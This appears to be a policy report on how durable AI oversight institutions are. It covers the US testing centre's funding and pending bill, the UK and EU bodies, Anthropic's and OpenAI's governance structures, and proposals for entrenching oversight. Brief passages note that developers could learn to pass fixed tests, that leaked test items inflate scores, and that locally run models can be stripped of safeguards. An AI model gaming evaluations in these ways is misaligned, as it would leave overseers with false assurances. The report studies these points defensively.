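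The British institute is also close to the head of government, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. So closeness alone needn't ruin a testing office. The American arrangement is more worrying because it followed the removal of one director and an order to stop publishing. If the White House ignored or changed a finding about an American model, the public might have no earlier version to compare it with.

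The centre has been renamed and three of its leaders may have relocated, but it still tests models. By David Lewis's test of whether an agency has ended, it would therefore count as surviving.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen?

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year. In a letter to Congress, ARI (2026) and other organisations compared this with the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work and the $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their technology. The loan was spread over 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year and bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million.

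Reports disagree about the funding gap with Britain because not all of them count the loan. The UK institute gets £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is almost nine times the American appropriation but slightly less than six times the total with the loan. The Associated Press says CAISI gets about one-eighth of the British budget, so it must have left out the loan, while Transformer's "almost six times" includes it. The smaller gap may be out of date, because the loan was meant to cover only the 2026 budget year, which ended in September, and the year before.

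The think tank IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power. IFP thinks the centre needs $26 million to do a basic version of its job and up to $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027.

IFP campaigns for a larger centre, so its estimate is not neutral. The estimate may still be too low in one respect, because IFP assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major updates, and tests have often become too easy for new models much sooner than that.

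### The bill to put it into law

The most advanced bill to give the centre a basis in statute is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Under the bill the centre would stay in NIST and become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. (A clerical line at the end of the draft still uses the second one.)

The bill would give the centre's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and a right to send findings directly to the National Security Council. That might have helped during the argument over Mythos. But the centre would get no power to make or enforce rules, and testing would remain voluntary for companies. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations, but would need a developer's consent to release information it had provided. No government in the United States could use that information to regulate the developer's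 activity.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports. It would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specialists hired outside normal civil service rules.

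A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors. Leading developers would have to use one but could ignore its advice. The bill's sponsors hadn't introduced it by the summer, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

The committee vote is the latest step on record for the smaller bill. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill. Even if it passes, the law would expire after five years. Lewis found that agencies with a basis in statute were safer, but this one would need another act of Congress to keep that protection.

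### Britain's steadier institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also began in 2023, under a Conservative government, and also changed its name after Labour won an election. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the institute's work had never centred on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He also gave it a new team to study the criminal use of AI.

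Both countries dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within a few months of each other, but the British institute has kept publishing and has far more money than its counterpart. A new name is a poor guide to whether an institution has changed. The British government has also kept its institute focused on models that might themselves become dangerous, as well as on criminals who misuse them. The institute still studies how to control systems whose goals differ from those of their makers.

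By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. According to Transformer, the institute's total staff was more than three times the size of CAISI's. The institute also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion and can test leading models before release.

According to Transformer, the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from the American centre, CAISI. This suggests that the British institute has managed to use its expertise more, despite being further from most of the companies. It is not a fair measure of skill, since developers choose what to include and CAISI may have passed on its findings privately. Many people think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington.

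Like CAISI, the British institute had no permanent director in the summer of 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been its interim director since September 2025. The vacancy seems to have done less damage there than at CAISI, perhaps because the chair, chief scientist and chief technology officer all had clear roles and no one had told the staff to stop publishing.

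The British institute's weakness is that no law gives it powers of its own or guarantees its existence. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a minister could cut its budget or fold it into another office without asking Parliament to repeal anything. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on their cooperation, and a company could refuse to hand over its next model.

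### Europe's stronger powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024. The EU's AI Act then gave the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, and required it to exercise them through the office. Most duties for the companies that provide these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

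The Commission has powers that no American or British testing office has. It can demand documents from a developer, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

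Part of the Act has been delayed despite the legal powers behind it. Most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards for companies to follow weren't ready. The new dates are December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts.

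The deferral left the rules for general-purpose models in force, and national authorities will enforce many of the postponed duties anyway. It still shows that a law can set a deadline before anyone has prepared the means to meet it, as Germany's law did for choosing a waste site. But the Commission had to propose the change openly and get the European Parliament and the member states to agree, whereas the American government stopped CAISI's reports with an instruction to staff.

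The office's expertise is harder to judge. The Commission appointed Lucilla Sioli, one of its own officials, to lead it in 2024, and by 2025 it had around 125 staff. Many of them worked on research funding or on promoting European AI, which left far fewer to examine models. The office has hired outside contractors for technical help, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. Contractors let a new regulator start work quickly, but they take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends. Because the office can order a company to withdraw a model, it needs staff of its own who can tell whether the company's explanation is plausible.

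| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | No statute; some testing work given to other agencies | No statute; clearer focus on security since 2025 | Powers in law, enforceable since August 2026; other parts of the Act delayed |
| Knowledge | Skilled staff, but departures and fewer public findings | More than 100 technical staff and regular publication | A mixture of officials, contractors and outside scientists |
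| Money | $10 million a year and a temporary loan | £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |

None of the three bodies has closed, but three years is too short to show much about how durable they are. If each had a 4% chance of ending every year, close to the average for Lewis's agencies, the chance that all three would survive their first three years would be about 69%. With a yearly risk of 1%, that chance would be 91%, so survival was likely in either case. Europe's enforcement powers are only a few months old, and no change of government has tested them.

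### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Investors in an AI company can gain from a risky release while other people bear much of the harm. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give some control to people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and that number was designed to grow to a majority of the board.

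The trust used this power slowly. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board.

The trustees have a right to advance notice of some major decisions, but they can't veto a model's release. To stop one, they would have to rely on the directors they appointed, who also have duties to the company and its shareholders. They could replace a director who ignored their concerns, though perhaps not before the release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it lets investors remove the check on themselves if nearly all of them agree.

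The trust's formal mandate has therefore grown stronger since 2023, while the company's safety promises have become looser. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. The previous policy required the board to consult the trust about such changes. Outsiders have no easy way to find out whether any trustees objected.

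The trustees have also changed. Two of the original five left within a year, including Paul Christiano, who moved to the US AI Safety Institute. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, joined in January 2026. New trustees can bring useful experience, and having no stake in Anthropic makes them more independent. But they have no testing staff of their own, so they probably have to learn most of what they know about unreleased models from the company they oversee.

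### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its nonprofit board later controlled the company that developed its models. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for jobs Microsoft had offered, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

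The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft, and without them the directors would have controlled very little. As at Yucca Mountain, the formal rules stayed the same, but OpenAI's staff and main investor could still reverse the board's decision. This is only one case, and the directors had explained themselves badly, so it doesn't prove that such a board can never remove a chief executive.

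In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. The foundation appoints all the corporation's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a model's release, which on paper is a more direct veto than Anthropic's trustees have.

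At the time of the change, nearly all of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Directors who approve a plan on the company's board may be reluctant to block it on the foundation's. Delaware's attorney general, who oversees the nonprofit along with California's attorney general, therefore asked OpenAI to ensure within a year that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board. The two attorneys general can also enforce the promises OpenAI made to them, whereas Anthropic's trust has no comparable agreement with a public official.

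The foundation has far more money than any of the public offices. At the reorganisation it owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and it promised to spend $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from the risks of AI. But the stake gives it a reason to avoid decisions that hurt the business. If stopping a model lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation's stake would lose about $1.3 billion, nearly fifteen times the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

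## Should AI oversight be made hard to change?

A British minister could close the AI Security Institute without a vote in Parliament, and an instruction to staff was enough to stop the American centre's reports. Entrenchment means deliberately making a rule or institution hard for later governments or managers to change, for instance by writing it into a statute, protecting its head from dismissal, or requiring more than a simple majority to amend it.

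### The argument for entrenchment

The argument for making AI oversight hard to change is that if AI needs oversight for decades, the overseer will work under governments that did not create it and may not want it. Even in ten years, most democracies hold at least two national elections.

The benefits of oversight are also spread thinly, while the costs fall on a few companies. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups rarely organise when each member has little at stake. Suppose a testing rule is worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people and costs five developers $100 million a year each. The public gains $1.5 billion a year and the companies lose $500 million. But hardly anyone will write to a legislator over $5, and each company can afford a team of lobbyists.

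If that is right, a mandate that is easy to revise will weaken, because the companies will keep asking for small changes and few people will object. Supporters should therefore act while the public is paying attention, perhaps after an accident, and make the mandate too hard to change through ordinary lobbying.

The weakest premise is that organised companies always want less oversight. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed an independent oversight body before Congress in 2023. A large developer may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Lobbying could then produce strict rules that protect large developers rather than the public, and entrenchment would preserve those rules too.

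### Building the bargain into the agency

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why a legislature that waits until an agency strays often fails to correct it. The paper's model can be simplified to a scale from 0 to 100 for how strictly an agency tests AI models. The House wants 80, the Senate 60 and the president 30, and they compromise on 55.

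If the agency then tests at only 45, the House and Senate would like to restore the deal, but the president prefers 45 and can veto their bill. If the agency moves to 65, the House will block the correction instead. Wherever the agency settles between 30 and 80, somebody with a veto likes the result better than the original bargain. (The model ignores the possibility that Congress overrides a veto.)

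Their answer was to build the bargain into the agency's structure and procedures before it starts work. In 1977, for example, Congress made the Environmental Protection Agency keep a fuller written record and explain the basis for its air-pollution rules more clearly. A law can also make it easy for the people it benefits to complain when the agency neglects them. McCubbins and colleagues call this a "fire alarm", and it requires less work from politicians than constant inspection.

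Evidence is mixed on whether procedures keep an agency loyal to those people. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, paid doctors. The agency in charge responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's opponents also help design it. In passages quoted on adambrown.info, he warns that opponents will keep looking for chances to impose structures that hamper the agency, and that the choices made at its founding usually last longest. When Congress created a workplace safety regulator in 1970, unions wanted the Labor Department to hold all the powers, while business groups wanted to divide them. The compromise gave research and appeals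 to two separate bodies.

The House bill for the American AI testing centre would stop governments from using information a developer had provided to regulate that developer, which fits Moe's account. But companies might not cooperate without this limit, and there is no public evidence that opponents of regulation asked for it. Entrenching the bill as it stands would still entrench the limit.

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 lasted significantly longer if they had some protection from the president, such as fixed terms for their leaders or a limit on how many leaders could come from one party. This result was not obvious in advance, because Congress can repeal whatever an earlier Congress wrote.

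Lewis thinks protected agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them. Congress may also protect the agencies it values most and would have kept anyway. Protected agencies can still be closed. In 1938 Senator Harry Truman wanted the independent Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate waterways because "Transportation should be no political football", but Congress abolished the commission in 1995.

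Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traced American reforms after they became law. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the committees that had granted them kept their power and soon began adding new breaks. Airline deregulation, passed in 1978, lasted much better. Congress closed the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines then spent heavily on business plans that depended on competition. Patashnik concluded that reforms survive when they break up the institutions behind the old policy and give people a reason to invest in the new one.

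An AI testing regime could gain supporters in the same way. If insurers set their prices by a model's test results and hospitals refused to buy untested models, both would have a reason to defend the tests. Their support could protect an overseer better than a clause in a statute, which did not save the programme at Yucca Mountain.

### Rules that fail by staying the same

The political scientist Jacob Hacker described how a policy can fail without being repealed. In policy drift, the rule stays the same while the world changes around it, so its effect changes. (Political drift comes from governments changing their priorities.) In one example of policy drift, Congress left the US federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, so the wage lost roughly a third of its value.

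Opponents of a rule may prefer letting it become outdated to repealing it, because they only have to block updates. This is a serious problem with making rules hard to change, since the obstacles that stop a later government from weakening a rule can also stop it from repairing one.

Fixed thresholds in AI law can become outdated within a few years. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses a "systemic risk". In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that trend continued, a model trained four years later could match the performance of one at the threshold with about one sixty-fourth of the computing,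 and the rule would not cover the newer model.

The EU's law lets the Commission change this threshold without new legislation, so the Commission can keep it up to date. If changing the threshold required a supermajority, it would probably become obsolete.

### Who inherits an entrenched body?

Protecting regulators from dismissal makes it just as hard to remove one who has grown too friendly with developers, perhaps in the hope of working for one, as it is to remove one whose decisions developers dislike.

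A government with bad aims could also inherit the whole system. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this danger for governments that use AI in administrative decisions. Officials use standard criteria to check whether each proposed decision is lawful, and flag any that fail. Stable criteria make openly illegal acts easier to catch, but they also let an insider submit a doubtful order, see what triggers the flag, reword the order and try again.

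Suppose each version has a 2% chance of passing the review and doing lasting damage. Ten attempts give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred attempts give 87%. The total risk under a bad successor is then

*F* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*F*₀

where *F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds and *p* is the chance that abuse within the rules does. Some invented numbers show how standardising the review can help at first and then do harm:

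| Review criteria | Open abuse succeeds (*F*₀) | Abuse within the rules succeeds (*p*) | Total risk (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Fairly standard | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Highly standard | 15% | 35% | 45% |

Good records always reduce the risk in Peterson's model, because they help outsiders detect abuse. The danger comes from a predictable standard for approval, which insiders can learn. The remedies are to limit how many versions an official can submit, to separate the reviewers from the people who carry out decisions, and to let courts reverse abuses quickly. A later democratic government may repair only part of the damage, because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

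The paper has no data, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does. Peterson also concedes that clearer rules may leave fewer grey areas to exploit. The model does not cover offices that test other people's AI, but some of its reasoning applies to them. An administration could learn how to use a fixed test to favour one company, and a developer could learn how to pass it.

Entrenchment also limits what later voters can decide. People in 2046 will know far more about AI than the drafters of a law in 2026. If changing that law required a two-thirds majority, a minority could keep a policy that most voters had rejected.

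*Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Stephenson 2008) argues that insulating an agency somewhat from elected leaders can bring policy closer to what the majority wants, because those leaders usually stand to one side of the majority. Suppose voters want a strictness of 50, while presidents alternate between 30 and 70. An agency that always obeys the president is always 20 points away from the voters, even though its average over time matches what they want.

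Suppose the agency's own officials prefer 65. If nobody could influence them, policy would always be 15 points off. If the agency settled halfway between its officials and the president, policy would alternate between 47.5 and 67.5, an average of 10 points off. The halfway arrangement would lose this advantage if the officials held more extreme views, so the argument supports moderate insulation but not an overseer that answers to nobody.

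### Protection from dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

Fixed terms are meant to let officials outlast the politicians who appointed them. Staggering them slows any takeover. If five commissioners serve five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a new president normally has to wait until the third year to appoint a majority. This works only if the president can't dismiss sitting commissioners.

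In the United States, the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because they did not fit the administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

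The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises this power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or takes them to court. A commission that licensed AI models would almost certainly do at least one of these things. Wilf-Townsend therefore concludes that an independent federal AI commission, one of the most popular proposals for governing AI, is no longer possible.

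The Court left a few exceptions open. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it kept the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. It did not rule on specialist judges, such as those of the Tax Court. It also distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate.

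A body that only tested models and reported to Congress might therefore be able to have a head protected from at-will removal, though the Court did not rule on such a body. The body would have to give up any power to stop a model's release.

Congress still has other tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It can require Senate approval for more posts, prescribe how an agency makes decisions, or require a minimum number of commissioners to take part. It could also require four votes out of five on a commission where no party may hold more than three seats, so that the president's party could not act alone.

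These rules are better at stopping an agency from acting than at making it act. A president who wanted no AI oversight could dismiss enough commissioners to leave the rest without a quorum. The Congressional Research Service adds that the ruling may weaken the job protection of lower-ranking officers and civil servants, who would include a testing office's scientists.

MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects the decision to change fairly little. Presidents could already choose each commission's chair, who sets its priorities, so policy changed with the president. The Federal Communications Commission imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers under Obama's chair and repealed them under Trump's. MacCarthy would still give a digital regulator members from both parties, because they can at least argue with one another. MacCarthy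 is right that the decision changes little about an agency's general direction, but a dissenting commissioner with a secure job could also have warned the public when the chair ignored a dangerous result.

Wilf-Townsend would move some of the work to private auditors under federal supervision, since a president could not dismiss them with a letter. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of leading AI developers' safety practices. But private auditors bring back the problem of capture. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors systematically under-reported pollution when the factories they audited chose and paid them. When researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell.

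Other countries can still protect officials from dismissal, but this protection may work too slowly. EU law requires national data-protection authorities to be independent. Hungary nevertheless abolished its data-protection commissioner's office at the end of 2011, nearly three years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this was illegal, but the commissioner did not get the job back.

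### Review dates and sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This protects later voters from outdated rules, but an oversight agency's supporters must win every renewal vote, and its opponents can end it by delaying a vote past the deadline.

The American programme for securing dangerous chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspectors lost their authority. Congress had still not restored it two years later. The House bill for the AI testing centre creates the same risk because it would expire after five years.

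A review date is safer for an overseer because the law stays in force while people reconsider it, but a legislature can ignore the review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on an aviation standard that specifies which changes require a software tool to be approved again. The paper proposes that every AI governance document name the events that make it out of date, a maximum time before the next review, and the person responsible for starting that review.

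The paper finds that no current AI rules do all this. The EU's AI Act schedules regular reviews, so the list of events is probably the more neglected part. For an AI testing rule, these events might include the first model to pass every test, or an accident that the tests should have predicted.

### How long have AI measures lasted?

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares how durable different kinds of AI measure are. Most of the paper concerns North Carolina's rules for its own use of AI, but a short section covers the United States, the EU and Canada.

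| Kind of measure | Main example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | American agencies had to list their AI systems from December 2020 | The lists survived two changes of president |
| Administrative | A 2024 American memorandum gave people notice of AI use, a way to opt out, human review and appeals | Its 2025 replacement dropped notice and the opt-out but kept appeals and human oversight |
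| Statutory | The EU's AI Act gave people ways to challenge decisions | The law remains, but many duties will start late |

Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that the executive measures came quickly and lasted, the administrative ones came quickly but were easy to revoke, and the statutory ones came slowly but were durable. They infer that a measure's form determines how long its protection lasts.

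A handful of cases from two countries and the EU can't support such a general rule, and other examples suggest the opposite. Biden's executive order on AI lasted only fifteen months, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, published before that order, remains in effect, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the original's main duties took effect.

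The comparison also confuses the effect of a measure's form with the effect of its content. A list of the government's own AI systems costs little and restricts no company, so few people have a reason to oppose it. Congress also required the lists by statute in 2022, so the executive order alone can't explain their survival. The EU's postponed duties have not started, so their durability is still unknown. The safest reading is that measures tend to last when they bother nobody powerful, and an overseer that does its job is likely to bother powerful people.

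### Fixing the duty and leaving the methods open

A middle position is to make the overseer's duties hard to change but let it revise its methods. A statute could require an office to test the most capable AI systems for severe dangers and publish its findings, and guarantee it access to those systems. The office would choose the tests and adjust the thresholds through a quicker procedure.

This avoids much of the trouble with policy drift. The history of constitutions offers some indirect support, since those that were easier to amend tended to last longer. The approach also fits La Porte and Keller's idea of constancy, which leaves room for new methods. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a similar division. It proposes letting only a supermajority change the budgets of bodies that work on prevention, but it also warns against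 locking the values of 2026 into systems that may still be running in 2050. Its support comes from simulations of an imagined future, so it is more a proposal than evidence.

The duty is hard to word well. If it names today's products, it could become as outdated as some old charitable purposes, but a duty to "promote safe AI" is so vague that almost any activity would satisfy it. A duty that names harms, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system, should last longer than one that names technologies. New dangers will still appear, so the office would need permission to add to the list of harms.

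Control over methods also gives a hostile government a way around the duty. It could leave the statute alone and appoint a director who replaced a demanding test with one that every model passed. The office would still test models and publish reports, as the law required. Based on McCubbins and colleagues' model, the legislature might be unable to agree on a correction afterwards, especially if the president preferred the easier test.

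The law should therefore protect the methods too, though less strongly than the duty itself. It could let the office add or tighten a test immediately, but require it to publish its reasons and take outside comments before dropping or loosening one. This would keep some bad tests in place longer. The office could also run the old test alongside its replacement for a year and publish both sets of results, so outsiders could see which models passed the new test but failed the old one.

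## Which design features would keep AI oversight effective?

Running an old test beside its replacement for a year takes money, staff and access to the models, and an AI oversight body could lose any of these. The older institutions relied on seven features that might protect these resources: duties with dates, reserved money, independent custodians, a short public file, overlapping staff and regular exercises, supporters with a stake in the work, and defaults that stay in force if the overseer fails. Each feature worked only under certain conditions, and AI doesn't meet all of them.

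### How far the comparison goes

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) aged much faster than a survey of the rock at Forsmark, which stays useful for decades. The assessment is dated 8 July and covers a Chinese model released on 16 June. NIST records that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so CAISI's findings described the company's newest model for about five weeks at most.

AI companies can also outbid their overseers for staff. IFP bases its estimate of CAISI's costs on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and expects senior researchers to require higher pay. Leading developers pay some researchers several times as much. Waste regulators also lose engineers to industry, but the pay gap there is probably smaller.

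A nuclear inspector usually has a legal right to enter the plant, while American AI testers need the company's agreement. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. The EU's AI Office is better placed because the Commission can legally demand access.

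AI also has nothing like a sealed repository, because no later government can seal away a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2's safeguards resisted malicious requests, but cautions that people who run the model on their own computers can get around them.

Some historians doubt the nuclear comparison for other reasons. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich describes the usual objections that governments held most of the dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas companies lead AI development, and that nothing in AI's history compares with Hiroshima.

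Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, is just as wary of simple contrasts between nuclear technology and AI. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, so that line is less clear than people often suggest when they say AI lacks one. Governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority, and they adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones.

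The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that templates from other dangerous technologies don't fit AI, because it progresses rapidly, has many uses and can be copied at almost no cost. The paper still refers to the RAND Corporation's role in nuclear strategy when it proposes an independent research institution with a long time horizon.

Most of these objections concern the hazard. The history of waste agencies and gene banks is more useful for understanding what happens to the organisation, because an AI oversight office also has to get through elections, budget cuts and retirements. Features that help with those should carry over better than features that depend on geological disposal or cold storage.

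### Duties with dates

Finland's dates worked because each one gave somebody a task to finish soon, unlike the distant Dutch deadline of 2100.

An AI overseer could also work in steps, but the release of a new model is a better trigger than a calendar date. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that leading companies submit models for review up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering the model in the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, because faster research could make any fixed review schedule too slow.

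New laws can also start too late. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 59 days after GLM-5.2. At that pace, a company could release nine more models before the evaluators arrived.

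The same bill would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. No nuclear waste regulator can do the same, since nobody can change how fast plutonium decays. If such limits worked, they would give the overseer's other work more time to take effect.

A deadline also needs someone to check whether people meet it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. According to ABC News, the administration had not said by early November how it would monitor the voluntary safety pact that Trump asked AI companies in September to follow.

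Moderate evidence supports dated steps. Finland is one good example, but all ten countries in Dekker and van Est's comparison had adopted a stepwise approach, including those that stalled.

### Money that arrives without a vote

The American waste programme has $51.4 billion that it can't spend, while the Swedish and Finnish funds release money as the work gets done. A reserve therefore protects an overseer only if the overseer can draw on it without asking the legislature every year.

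AI companies are the obvious source of funding for oversight. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would fund the review body's staff and computing, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan copies FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. But companies that pay for an examiner may come to control it. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which charged the issuers whose securities they rated, a practice that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

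Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". A single agreement would cover several years of funding and access to a company's models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

That would be better than an ordinary donation, but the company could still refuse to renew the agreement. A compulsory fee, like the one Swedish reactor owners pay, would be safer. If five developers split IFP's estimated $84 million a year equally, each would pay $16.8 million.

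IFP also lists some smaller sources of funding. A new foundation could accept gifts for work at NIST, the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. These could help in a lean year, but gifts depend on donors, and the commerce secretary could refuse to use the department's fund. IFP concedes that CAISI would still need regular appropriations for its core work.

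Yucca Mountain is strong evidence that yearly funding votes can leave a programme without money, although the less controversial Office of Legacy Management has survived on such votes. AI testing is more likely than that office's work to have powerful opponents.

### Copies in other hands

ICARDA could rebuild its seed collection because copies of the seeds were stored in Norway, which was not at war. AI testing offices could likewise hold copies of one another's tests.

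The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, provides some of the groundwork with shared advice on how to design, code, run and debug automated tests and track the results. Offices that use similar methods could take over one another's tests more easily.

But a test question, unlike a seed, can lose its value when it is copied. If a question leaks, developers may train a model on it, even by accident, and the model can then pass without the ability the test measures. For reasons like this, CAISI keeps some of its tests private, including PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. Every extra custodian is another possible source of a leak. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's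 most valuable targets for spies.

As a compromise, the British institute could hold an encrypted copy of CAISI's tests that only CAISI or its legal successor could open, similar to the sealed boxes at Svalbard. The contract should name that successor, which Svalbard's contract does not, and someone should check the copy from time to time.

ICARDA's recovery is good evidence that backup copies work when trained people survive to use them. It is weaker evidence for AI testing, because copies can't replace a company's cooperation.

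### A short public file

Nobody can yet know whether the key information file for Forsmark will work, because most of its intended readers have not been born. An AI office needs a similar file for people who will need it much sooner, such as a director whose predecessor left suddenly or a committee deciding whether to renew the budget. The file could be about 40 pages long and explain the office's powers, list the models it has tested, give its limits and the reasons for them, and say where to find the detailed records.

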